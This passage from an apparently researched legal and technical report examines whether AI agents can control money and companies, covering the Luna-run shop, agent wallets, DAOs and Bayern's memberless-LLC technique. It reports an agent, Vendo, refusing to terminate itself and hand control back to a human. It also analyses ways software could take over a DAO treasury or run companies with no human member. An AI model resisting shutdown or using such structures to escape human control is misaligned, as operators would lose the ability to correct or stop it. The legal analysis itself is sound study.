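The first dismissal, in August 2026, tested this arrangement. Four months earlier, the shop's blog had said that Luna could "technically" fire people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

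Accounts differ on how much Luna can spend without permission. Petersson has described it as having full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna told Sherwood News that a named employee handles some financial approvals, and that it takes large capital expenses and changes in opening hours to "the board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. Luna's statements are unreliable. It once told NBC why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed to say that the shop sold no tea. But its account of purchase approvals agrees with the Moneywise report.

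An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot went further and wrote that people must rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes. That seems too strong, since the shop's blog mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that nobody approved in advance. Luna probably makes small purchases freely and needs permission for large ones, as many human shop managers do.

The shop has lost money. By late April Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000. By September the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. Five months' rent would be about $37,500, or $52,500 with the early spending on stock, before any wages. That is more than the $40,000 drop in the balance, so Andon Labs was probably paying some of the bills from other funds, unless sales improved far more than the SFGate visit suggests.

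Andon Labs can also end the experiment, since Luna runs on its infrastructure. Before a conference in June, a *Fortune* employee asked another of the company's agents, Vendo, to terminate itself and return control to a human. Vendo refused, and Lichtenberg reports that this gave Petersson pause. Such a refusal protects an agent from customers but not from whoever runs the computers.

Luna was still managing the shop in November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Andon Labs has begun offering the underlying system, Pion, to other businesses as a research preview. Pion gives agents access to email, phones and banking. If it succeeds, there may soon be many more agents like Luna, each with a business owner behind it instead of Andon Labs.

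### Commercial agent wallets

Companies that sell wallets for agents compete to make it safe for a customer to let an agent spend money. The customer therefore has to remain the root authority, whose permissions override everyone else's.

MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, offers a version for agents. Its documentation calls the product "fully self-custodial", where "self" refers to the human customer rather than the agent. The agent can send tokens, trade, place bets on prediction markets and pay for online services, but only within limits the customer sets. In several of the documented examples, such as swapping one token for another or buying a flight, the agent first confirms the details with the customer.

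MetaMask also checks supported transactions on Ethereum-type networks, and the customer cannot opt out. The software first simulates the transaction to see how it would change the wallet's balances. A security service called Blockaid then scans it for threats. MetaMask blocks transactions flagged as malicious and holds suspicious ones until the customer approves them. Finally, it sends the transaction by a route that makes it harder for other traders to profit from seeing it early. MetaMask offers up to $10,000 a month in compensation if an eligible transaction that passed as safe turns out badly.

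These checks would help against a trick like the one that defeated Freysa, but they also create more ways to stop a payment. The customer can refuse it, or the scanner can misclassify and block a payment that both the agent and the customer want.

Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. A person signs in with a code sent by email and can cap what the agent spends per transaction or per session. The private key stays in enclaves that Coinbase runs, so the agent can request a signature but never sees the key. Coinbase screens the transactions and can decline risky ones. Developers who build their own agents can use Coinbase's server wallet, which has similar protection. They hold the credentials that authorize signatures and can write rules about amounts and recipients.

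In both products the person can cut off the agent's access to the money, for instance by ending its session or moving the money elsewhere. Coinbase can block transactions more directly because its own machines produce the signatures. Neither product would help an AI system keep money from its owner.

### Agents that formed companies

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Claw Times reports that the agent also opened a bank account and created a crypto wallet, and that no human told it what to do at any step.

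The evidence for this autonomy comes from ClawBank itself, so Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the story as a claim by Manfred's developers. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, qualified even the claim to be first with the words "To the company's knowledge". An earlier blog post, *Day 1*, written in the voice of Anthropic's Claude, describes an AI filing the papers for its own consulting company. That claim is no better verified, and the post is weak evidence of who signed.

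Manfred may well have filled in the forms, since they are short and an agent that can use a web browser can complete them. But the tax form is the best evidence that a human was still involved. Applicants for an employer identification number must name a "responsible party" on Form SS-4, meaning someone who controls the business or its funds. Since 2019 the IRS has required this to be an individual, unless the applicant is a government body. Claw Times reports that Manfred received its number in seconds. The online application issues a number within minutes, but the applicant must first enter the responsible party's own taxpayer number.

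If the application followed the rules, the IRS has a human on record as the person responsible for Aineko. Conder is an obvious candidate, because he runs ClawBank and his software firm is in Kent, Ohio, but the announcement does not prove that the name is his. The person named may have made no decisions. ClawBank's account supports the claim that no human told Aineko what to do, but not the claim that no human is responsible for it.

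A commercial service launched later that month is more open about the human's role. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, announced that an agent could form a business "that holds its own money" and open a bank account for it through the financial company Meow. According to Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, the human operator pastes a prompt into a chatbot, then gives the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner. The operator must also pass an identity check. About fifteen minutes later, the LLC exists and has an account and a card.

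The LLC then has legal title to the money and the agent can spend it, which is a more solid arrangement than Truth Terminal's wallet. But Meow recommends it to protect the operator. If someone compromises the agent, it can lose only the LLC's operating balance, not the operator's other funds. The human still owns the LLC and gives the agent a limited part of the business to run.

The table sets each case against the people who could still intervene.

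| Case | What the agent could do | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Write posts that attracted gifts of tokens | Andy Ayrey, who managed the wallet and sold tokens |
| Freysa | Release a prize fund | The developers, who ran the software around the model |
| Nous Research and Flashbots | Use accounts and a wallet whose secrets were in an enclave | The machine's operator, X, and the developers once the timer expired |
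| Andon Market | Run a shop and spend from its account | Andon Labs, as tenant, owner, employer and approver of large purchases |
| MetaMask and Coinbase wallets | Trade and pay within set limits | The customer, and the wallet company's transaction checks |
| Aineko LLC | File company and tax papers, by ClawBank's account | The individual whom the IRS requires as responsible party |
| LLCs formed through Meow | Spend the company's operating balance | The beneficial owner, after an identity check |

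## Can a decentralized autonomous organization be the owner?

A DAO can own property once the law recognizes it as an entity, but the main statutes that recognize DAOs all require at least one legal person as a member, and several also require a human in control. An AI system can still vote in a DAO, because the smart contracts that count the votes check only signatures and balances. With enough tokens, it could direct the treasury without depending on a single person or company, unlike Truth Terminal, which depended on Ayrey, and Luna, which depended on Andon Labs.

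Blaszczyk's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* cites an October 2023 count of more than 19,000 DAOs, whose treasuries held over $17 billion in total. The most important use of DAOs is to govern financial programs on blockchains. People have also used them to raise money for Ukraine and to bid for an original copy of the US Constitution.

### From proposal to payment

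Suppose the backup program's customers turn its business into a DAO. One smart contract holds a treasury of $500,000 in stablecoins, and another counts the votes. The DAO has issued 1,000,000 governance tokens, each worth one vote. Anyone with 10,000 tokens can make a proposal, which passes if it gets at least 40,000 votes in favor and more votes for than against.

A customer who wants more disk space proposes to pay a storage seller $20,000. The proposal contains the exact instruction for the treasury contract, including the amount and the seller's address, and an explanation for human readers. The voting contract records how many tokens each address holds at a set moment, so nobody can vote twice with the same tokens by moving them to another address. Holders then have three days to sign their votes with their private keys.

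If the proposal passes, it waits another two days under a timelock, which gives the losing side time to spot a theft or sell its tokens. After that, anyone can send the transaction that triggers the instruction, and the treasury contract pays the seller without needing an officer's approval. The contract carries out only the instruction, so it would pay even if the explanation were false.

Many DAOs automate less than this. They hold the vote on an ordinary website, which is quick and free for voters. A small group of people who share control of a wallet then makes the payment, so the vote is only advice to them.

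### Where people keep power

Even a fully automatic DAO usually leaves some people with more power than their votes give them. For example, the developers may have kept an admin key. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a developer of bZx, a crypto lending and trading project, into opening a malicious email. The hacker got private keys that controlled parts of the project without a vote by token holders, and took about $55 million.

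Some DAOs set up an emergency committee because a hacker can empty a treasury in minutes, while a vote takes days. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, introduced its DAO in 2023 with a security council of 12 people. Any nine of them, acting together, could change the network's code in an emergency without waiting for the token holders to vote.

Most token holders don't vote on routine proposals, so the few with the most tokens tend to decide them. According to Coinspeaker, the plaintiff in a lawsuit against Lido, one of the largest DAOs, alleged that founders and early investors held 64% of the tokens.

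Website operators also have some control, because most people vote and trade through a site that turns their clicks into transactions. An operator can hide a proposal or turn a user away. A program can send transactions straight to the contracts without the site, but its human customers probably need it.

### Software with 51% of the votes

Suppose the backup program holds 510,000 of the tokens, at an address whose key only the program can use. It can propose the $20,000 payment and pass it even if every other holder votes against it, and it can defeat anything the others propose. It could also use its votes to change storage sellers, raise the number of tokens a holder needs to make a proposal, or send the whole $500,000 to its own wallet. Any of these would take five days.

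In April 2022 an attacker used a program to borrow about $1 billion in crypto for a single transaction, and used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. Beanstalk's rules let a two-thirds majority immediately carry out any proposal that was at least a day old. The attacker passed a proposal that emptied the treasury, then repaid the loan in the same transaction. The voting system worked as written, and the project lost about $182 million.

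The backup program might need far less than 51%. If holders of only 60,000 other tokens vote, the program can outvote them with 60,001, about 6% of the total. Some DAOs make takeovers harder by requiring major decisions to win two thirds of the votes cast. With 510,000 votes in favor, the program would still win unless holders of more than 255,000 tokens voted against it. That is a little over half of the other holders' tokens, so the program would lose only if turnout were unusually high.

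The program's votes affect only what the contracts' rules cover, so it cannot sign a lease by voting. If a committee can cancel proposals during the timelock, it can cancel the program's payments as often as the program proposes them. It can probably also cancel a proposal to abolish the committee. Someone with an admin key might rewrite the treasury contract or issue more tokens. If other holders received just over 20,000 new tokens, the program's share would fall below half. The stablecoin's issuer can also freeze the treasury.

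The program also has no title to the money it can direct. Who has title depends on how the law classifies the DAO.

### The default is a partnership

In California, as in most US states, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they file no paperwork and never intended to form one. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. If the backup DAO lost its customers' files and a court awarded the customers $2 million, the treasury would cover $500,000. The customers could collect the other $1.5 million from any one partner, who would then have to recover what they could from the rest. Nobody can sue the program for its share, so the human partners would bear that too.

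Some of the people who lost money in the bZx theft tested this theory in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They accused the project of negligence and sued alleged token holders as partners. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let the claim go ahead. According to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, the court held that the complaint adequately alleged a partnership. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so Blaszczyk goes too far in writing that the court found a partnership to exist.

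The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took a different route against the same project. In September 2022 it sued the project's DAO, by then called Ooki DAO, for offering leveraged trading without registering or checking its customers' identities. The founders had handed control to the token holders in 2021. According to the agency's complaint, they believed this would protect the project from regulators.

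Ooki DAO had no office or officers to receive the lawsuit, so the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Industry groups told the court that this was not proper service and that a DAO was a technology, not something that could be sued. In December 2022 the judge accepted that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and could be sued in its own name, but he also told the CFTC to serve the two founders as token holders.

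No one appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty and a permanent trading ban and ordered the website shut down. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* describes the ruling as holding that the CFTC had pleaded enough facts to show an unincorporated association. The ruling is a weak precedent because no defendant argued the other side. An AI-run DAO might notice a summons served through its chat box, but it would have to hire a human lawyer to answer it, because organizations cannot represent themselves in federal court.

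In the third case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the defendants contested the claims. Lido pools its customers' ether and uses it to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. According to Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, it raised its first money mainly by selling tokens to three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Andrew Samuels later bought tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and sued. Dynamis' *Samuels v. Lido DAO* reports that the complaint described Lido as having more than 70 employees, which makes it harder to argue that Lido was merely software.

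Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the court held on November 18, 2024, that Samuels had adequately alleged a partnership. The court made no findings of fact, and it treated one of the four investment firms, Robot Ventures, differently from the others, so The Defiant was wrong to write that the court had found all four to be general partners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the complaint alleged that the three large investors had taken part in governance, but did not allege this of Robot Ventures. Whether Lido is a partnership remains open until the court sees fuller evidence. In September 2025 the same court ruled that the right to move the dispute to private arbitration had lapsed because the request came after months of litigation (Duane Morris discusses the decision).

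If voting makes token holders liable, careful investors have a reason not to vote. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger made this objection in 2022, when the agency treated Ooki's voters, but not its other token holders, as members of the association. The effect would be especially strong in a DAO where a program also holds tokens. The program has no personal assets for a court to reach, so it can vote without this risk, and it needs fewer tokens to win when human holders abstain.

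None of these courts considered what happens when some of the voters are programs. A partnership needs at least two persons, and software is not a person. If the backup program shared its DAO with many human holders, those humans could be partners without it. They would have title to the treasury through the partnership and owe its debts, including debts from decisions the program forced through. If the program shared the DAO with only one human, there would be no partnership, and a court might treat that human as the sole owner. If programs held every token, a court would probably look for whoever owned the programs.

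Some founders prefer to stay unregistered anyway. According to Blaszczyk, some of them believe the state could not enforce a judgment against a DAO, though he considers staying unregistered increasingly risky. The Ooki judgment gives this belief limited support, because the order could close a website that people hosted but could not delete smart contracts from a blockchain. An unregistered DAO might be enough for an AI system that only needed control of assets, but the system would have no standing in court if a hacker emptied the treasury.

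### Registered forms

Registration can give a DAO title to its treasury and protect its members from its debts. In 2021 Wyoming became the first state to let DAOs organize as a special kind of LLC, and Blaszczyk reports that several hundred have since done so. The original act let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" LLC if its smart contracts could be updated.

Wyoming let smart contracts alone manage a DAO for about a year. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed that option, and founders must now state how the members will manage the DAO and how much of the management will be algorithmic. The official summary, the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, describes this as clarifying that algorithmic management is a matter of degree. But under *§ 17-31-109* of the Wyoming Statutes, management must now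 belong to the members, or to the members and the smart contracts together.

The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) added a second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) amended that law from July 2026 but kept the main rules on membership and service of lawsuits. Many DAOs also consider the Marshall Islands, whose DAO law closely resembles Wyoming's original one. Its *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* still lets founders put a smart contract in charge of management.

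| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming nonprofit association | Marshall Islands DAO LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum membership | One | 100 | One |
| Identity disclosures | A public identifier for the smart contracts, but no public list of members | None for ordinary members; the association need not keep a list | Name, birth date, address, passport number and wallets of anyone with at least 25% of the interests or votes, or otherwise of whoever has control |
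| Registered agent | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory |
| Control by a human | Compulsory | No such rule | The registrar can dissolve a DAO that lacks it |
| Other grounds for dissolution | End of a fixed term; majority vote; an event named in the DAO's rules; a year without action; no lawful purpose; no members left | The method in its own rules, or otherwise a members' vote; a court order; fewer than 100 members, unless it can convert to an ordinary nonprofit association | End of a fixed term; members' vote; an event named in the DAO's rules; no lawful purpose, by the registrar's order; no members left |

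Wyoming requires at least one natural person, meaning a human, to control a DAO LLC. Under *§ 17-31-114* of the Wyoming Statutes, a DAO LLC must dissolve if no human controls it any longer. Blaszczyk points out that this makes the rules for DAO LLCs stricter than those for ordinary LLCs, which according to Bayern might continue with no members.

The DAO chapter does not define control, so the 51% example is a hard case. The human holders have 490,000 votes but cannot pass or block anything by themselves, so they seem to lack control. If one of them has an admin key that can override the program, a court might well find that this person has control. The human override would then protect the company from the risk created by the program's independence.

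Wyoming officials are unlikely to investigate who holds which keys. But any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the DAO, and the court must grant the request if it finds that one of the grounds applies. The other token holders might have a financial motive to ask. If the LLC had no debts and the treasury still held $500,000, their 49% would be worth $245,000 on dissolution. They could also claim the entire sum by arguing that the program was never a member, because only persons can be members, though whoever owns the program would presumably dispute that.

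Other Wyoming rules are easier for software to satisfy. A program could avoid the one-year limit on inactivity by passing a trivial proposal every few months. The requirement that every smart contract be updatable is a bigger problem, because whoever can update the treasury contract can redirect the money. But the statute does not specify who must have this power, so a vote that the program controls might meet the requirement.

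The LLC also needs an agent in the state to receive lawsuits and official letters, under *§ 17-31-105* of the Wyoming Statutes. The agent has no say over the treasury but can resign, and the DAO then has to find another. In the Marshall Islands there may be only one. The consolidated statute names MIDAO Directory Services as the registered agent, but the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023*, as passed, left the choice to regulations. CoinDesk's *Marshall Islands Further Strengthen's Law That Made DAOs Legal Entities* (2023) also reported that founders had to hire MIDAO. If so, the company could shut a DAO out by refusing to act for it.

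The Marshall Islands' disclosure rule is a bigger obstacle. CoinDesk described the original law as letting all but one member stay anonymous, but under the consolidated text, the backup program's 51% would exceed the 25% disclosure threshold, and the program has no passport number to report. Spreading the tokens over many addresses would not help, because the rule counts indirect holdings. If nobody reached 25%, the duty would pass to whoever had effective control, which would again be the program. Deliberately omitting the information is unlawful.

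A human could satisfy both laws by holding most of the tokens and letting software run the DAO day to day. This is workable for a business, and in the Marshall Islands the smart contract could even be the official manager. But the human could vote to dissolve the DAO at any time. Even if the human promised never to do so, the AI system would again be relying on a nominee's promise.

Newer legislation requires more human involvement. The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* requires each registered DAO to appoint a "responsible person" who answers for its activities. The responsible person must be an adult resident, or a local company that designates a human to act for it, and can reject a vote that would commit the DAO to something illegal or outside its stated purpose. If the position falls vacant, the DAO can vote only on a replacement, and the regulator can appoint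 a temporary one after ten business days. The act also directs DAOs to prevent any holder from gaining too much control, so letting a program hold 51% of the votes would almost certainly break the rules.

Vermont's blockchain LLC also includes a human role, according to Blaszczyk. Tennessee's 2022 law is looser and still allows management by smart contract, provided the members can amend the contract. Blaszczyk finds it unclear how little the members can be involved. Tennessee has since banned AI personhood, so it is an unpromising place to test that limit.

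### A DAO whose members are all companies

Wyoming's nonprofit association comes closest to a DAO with no human in it. It can own property and sue in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It may make organizational decisions by algorithm and use smart contracts that nobody can change. Wyoming's act does not require an administrator or human control. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, unless the association's own rules set a different threshold.

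The backup program still could not join, because a member must be a person, which the act defines as an individual, a corporation or another legal entity. The program's tokens might count in the voting contract, but they would not make it a legal member. However, the definition does not require any member to be human. An LLC could hold the tokens while the program controlled the LLC's wallet, and 100 such LLCs would meet the 100-member minimum. At Wyoming's usual fee of $100 each, forming them would cost about $10,000.

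Under the nonprofit rules, the association cannot pay out profits to its members. It can still run a profitable business if it uses the money for its common purpose, and it can pay reasonable compensation for services. An association that existed to provide free backups could charge some customers and spend the proceeds on servers for the program. The ban on paying out profits would put off investors, but it would be less of a problem for the program, which needs only enough money to cover its running costs.

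The 100 members must have joined by mutual consent for a common purpose, and a court could decide that 100 shell companies controlled by one program had never agreed to anything. Courts can also order an association to dissolve, and the act does not limit the grounds. Selling a building would require people, because the association must record a document that authorizes a named person to transfer it, and someone else must sign that document.

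The larger weakness is that each LLC has an owner. If 100 different people own the LLCs, the AI system has 100 nominees instead of one. That is safer than relying on Ayrey alone, because more than half of them would have to turn against the program to outvote it. If one person owns all 100, that person can take back every vote at once. Removing the humans entirely would require LLCs with no members. No DAO statute makes that possible, so it depends on whether an ordinary LLC can survive the departure of its last member.

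## How could a company with no members be run by software?

A founder could form an LLC, sign an operating agreement that puts software in charge, give the company its assets and then leave, so that no person owns the company. Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law already allows this. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that many states have adopted, supports his argument fairly well. The New York and Delaware statutes support it less, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Even if he is right, the company would still need people to create it and keep it registered.

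In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares, so that nobody owned it. Bayern later applied the idea to LLCs. Corporations are a poor fit for software. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that their managers must be human, whereas the law lets legal persons manage other kinds of firm. An LLC also does not need a board.

### Bayern's four steps

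Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the procedure as follows:

1. The founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as an autonomous system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any machines the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

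Suppose the developer of the backup program does this. Under her agreement, a message signed with the program's private key counts as the company's decision. She transfers the copyright in the code and $50,000 in bitcoin to the company, then signs a notice of withdrawal. When the program orders disk space, the LLC is the buyer, so it owes the price and can sue if the seller delivers nothing. The program owns none of these assets, but it controls the company that does.

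Bayern calls this a very close surrogate for legal personhood. He means personhood in private law only and leaves constitutional rights aside.

A founder can easily transfer a small program they wrote to the LLC. Transferring one of the most capable agents is much harder, because other companies own the models those agents run on. For example, Luna is built on Anthropic's Claude, so Andon Labs could not give Luna's model to an LLC. A founder could instead use a model with downloadable weights, but the LLC would probably still have to rent the computers to run it.

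In New York, an LLC that has not signed its own operating agreement is not a party to it, according to a ruling quoted in *Is a limited liability company a party to and bound by its own operating agreement?*, a post on the legal blog New York Business Divorce. Under the uniform act, the agreement binds the company whether or not it signs. If the developer alone signed a New York agreement and then withdrew, a court might find that the agreement no longer bound anyone. She could probably avoid this by signing once for herself and once for the company.

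When the developer withdraws, she loses her vote but may keep a financial interest. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) notes in a footnote that, by default, the uniform act divides any payout before dissolution equally among members and former members. The agreement can cancel former members' right to a share, and would have to if nobody is to have a claim on the program's earnings.

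Leaving doesn't protect her from lawsuits either. An LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own negligence, so a customer who lost files could still sue her for releasing a badly designed program. Bayern concedes that a selfish developer may have little reason to go to this trouble. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues suggest that a more likely founder is someone who wants a digital archive to last forever and trusts software more than human successors to run it.

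### Why the software does not have to be intelligent

Under Bayern's technique, a court would be enforcing the company's operating agreement, so it would not need to decide whether the software is conscious or intelligent enough to deserve personhood. Debates about AI personhood often focus on that question. Agreements already rely on calculations that no person checks. If software uses a complex formula to calculate what a company pays its owners, the result binds them even if none of them understands it. Bayern's operating agreement extends this from one payment to every decision the company makes.

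A company's agreement can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own acts, provided that a court can verify what the output was. Bayern and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. The output could be a signed message from the backup program or the stock count of a vending machine. Bayern chose this approach because the philosophical questions are so difficult that the law would fall behind the technology if it waited for answers.

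The software's competence still matters in practice, because an LLC that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, as Ooki DAO did. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend the company. The company could then survive a lawsuit even if its software were too simple to respond to one.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has raised a different problem, that an agreement to do whatever an algorithm decides may be too vague for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary. He is probably right, but precision has drawbacks. If the agreement specifies one version of the code, the program can never be updated. If it gives authority to any message signed with a certain key, a thief who copies the key can claim to control the company as well as its wallet.

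### When the last member leaves

Statutes need a rule for LLCs with no members because a company can lose all its members by accident. Gervais and Nay, who also discussed AI-run LLCs in *Science* in 2023, give the example of a firm whose partners have all died. Bayern describes a family LLC that passes from one parent to the other and, when the second parent dies, gives the children 30 days to decide whether to join. The company may then have no members for a month, and nobody would want it to collapse during that time.

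| Law | What happens when an LLC has no members | What the operating agreement can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, section 701 | It dissolves after 90 consecutive days. Under the 2013 text, holders of a majority of the rights to payouts can prevent this by admitting a new member in time. | The whole rule, according to the official comment |
| New York, section 701 | It dissolves, unless the last member's legal representative agrees within 180 days to continue it and to join or name a new member. | The length of the period, among other things |
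| Delaware, section 18-801 | It dissolves, unless within 90 days the last member's representative agrees to continue it with a new member, or a procedure in the agreement brings one in. | The length of the period and the procedure |
| Nevada, section 86.151 | It must have at least one member at all times after it starts business, subject to one exception. | Nothing in this section |

An LLC's operating agreement can replace the default rules in the LLC statute but not the mandatory ones. Under the uniform act, for example, a court's power to dissolve an LLC at a member's request is mandatory. If the 90-day rule is a default, the backup program's developer can write into the agreement that the company will continue indefinitely without members.

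The lawyer Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, argued in a 2017 blog post that an agreement cannot govern when an LLC must dissolve, because the uniform act does not expressly allow it. Bayern answers that an agreement can change any rule except those the act lists as unchangeable, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. In 2014 he admitted that the omission might be an oversight. The 2013 revision makes that unlikely, because its official comment describes all the dissolution rules as defaults except those on dissolution by a court or by the state.

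This is good evidence for Bayern's reading, and it could apply in many states. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern counts more than twenty states whose LLC laws are based on the uniform act. But legislatures often alter model laws before adopting them, so a founder would have to check the state's own version.

Under the 2013 text, someone who leaves an LLC normally keeps a right to payouts unless the agreement cancels it. If the developer forgot to cancel hers, she might be able to use it to admit a new member, who could then take control of the company from the program.

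Bayern's case is weaker in New York. He emphasizes that an LLC there can go without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its agreement provides, so a founder could presumably set the period at 1,000 years. But the period is a deadline for the last member's representative to continue the company with a new member, whose membership is backdated to when the last member's ended. A court could reasonably conclude that this provision does not help a company designed never to have another member.

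Delaware's rule has the same structure. Its definition of an LLC includes the words "having 1 or more members", which counts against a memberless company, although the statute also declares a policy of giving the maximum effect to freedom of contract. A founder who wanted the clearest wording would still do better in a state that had adopted the uniform act unchanged. Nevada is less promising because it requires at least one member once business begins, according to FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*.

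### Scherer's objection

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that Bayern's technique does not work under these statutes. In a passage Bayern quotes, Scherer writes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of one or more persons. It also gives management to members unless the company has managers, and it refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer infers from this wording that legislators intended humans to have ultimate control. He thinks a court would not let a clever agreement defeat the statute's intent and structure.

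Bayern replies that definitions only explain what words mean, while other sections set the rules. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes the uniform act, has told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules in definitions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the state's dissolution section provides for an LLC that temporarily has no members. Bayern argues that if the definition cannot rule out a memberless LLC for 180 days, a court cannot use it to limit how long an LLC may go without members.

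He gives the other wording even less weight. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so even an LLC with no members falls into one of the two categories. And "him or her" cannot mean that every manager is human, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

Bayern also points to LLCs that start without members. Lawyers create these "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one. The drafters of the uniform act debated this practice and chose to allow it. Virginia's statute also allows it and, by Bayern's reading, sets no default limit on how long an LLC can exist without members.

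These examples show that legislators had thought about memberless LLCs, but not that they would accept permanent ones. A shelf company has no members only until a customer buys it, and the family LLC only until the children decide. Bayern admits that a shelf company is different from one that software runs, and Bayern and colleagues concede that state LLC statutes often do not "permit or envision" an independent entity of this kind. Scherer's argument from purpose is considerably better than his argument from definitions, which is weak.

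German legal writers have debated for more than a century whether a company can exist without members. A German limited company can lose its only member if, for example, it inherits its own shares. In 1915 the lawyer Max Hachenburg claimed that such a company could continue indefinitely. Some later writers held that any act creating one was void. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the company can exist for a transitional period but must eventually dissolve. One reason is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues argue that this reason is much weaker if software can make the decisions.

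Recent legislation may strengthen Scherer's argument in some states. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, three of the four states that have banned AI personhood, base their LLC laws on the uniform act. The bans do not mention Bayern's technique by name, and he could reply that the LLC is the legal person, not the software. But a judge in one of these states would have some evidence that the legislature would not welcome a company run by software.

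Some critics of the result still accept the reading. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki wrote that Bayern had "demonstrated" the technique, but warned that it was dangerous.

### Would a court call the result absurd?

Courts sometimes refuse to apply a statute literally when the result would be absurd. Bayern accepts this principle and says he would not defend a literal reading that led to bad results. But he argues that the question would reach a court only after the company had been doing business for some time, when it would be hard to justify undoing everything.

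Bayern imagines an LLC, controlled by a robot, that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. Bayern asks what they have lost and what the court should order. If the court gave the house back to the seller, the seller might end up with both the house and the $350,000. If the LLC were an online storage broker, it might already have completed millions of transactions. He would rather have courts deal with any fraud or other harm directly than cancel the company because of its form.

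The example favors Bayern because neighbors have a weak claim, and people with money at stake would have stronger ones. If the backup program's developer owed money to a bank, the bank could argue that she had put her assets out of its reach. Her heirs might argue that the company dissolved 90 days after she left and that what remains belongs to them. If the LLC sued a storage seller who had taken $20,000 and delivered nothing, the seller could argue that nobody had authority to bring the case.

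Bayern's partial answer is that dissolution does not end an LLC immediately. It begins a winding-up period in which the company pays its debts, sells its property and can still sue. This can take years, and people who are not members can manage it. Bayern thinks an algorithm could too. Scherer had relied on a 1934 New York decision that described dissolution as the "utter extinction" of a corporation, but the state's highest court reversed it the following year. Winding up would give the program only temporary independence, and any assets left at the end would have to go to somebody.

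Bayern's best historical evidence is the one-person company. Early company laws were written for several people joining together, so a sole owner had to recruit others as members in name only. In the most famous case, Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, needed seven shareholders, so he gave one share each to his wife and five of their children and kept the rest. The House of Lords upheld the company in 1896.

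American courts also came to accept one-person companies. Bayern cites Warner Fuller, who wrote in 1938 that it was hard to find any authority for a one-person corporation in the statutes if they were taken at face value. In 1953 Bernard Cataldo doubted that legislators had intended limited liability to cover one-person corporations, but observed that courts had generally approved them anyway. Today everyone accepts that an LLC can have a single member.

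This history weakens Scherer's argument, because it shows that courts can let business practice go well beyond what legislators had in mind. But Salomon's company still had a member whom a judge could question and who had a personal interest in obeying the law. Going from one member to none removes the last such person, so it is a bigger change than going from seven to one.

### Two companies that own each other

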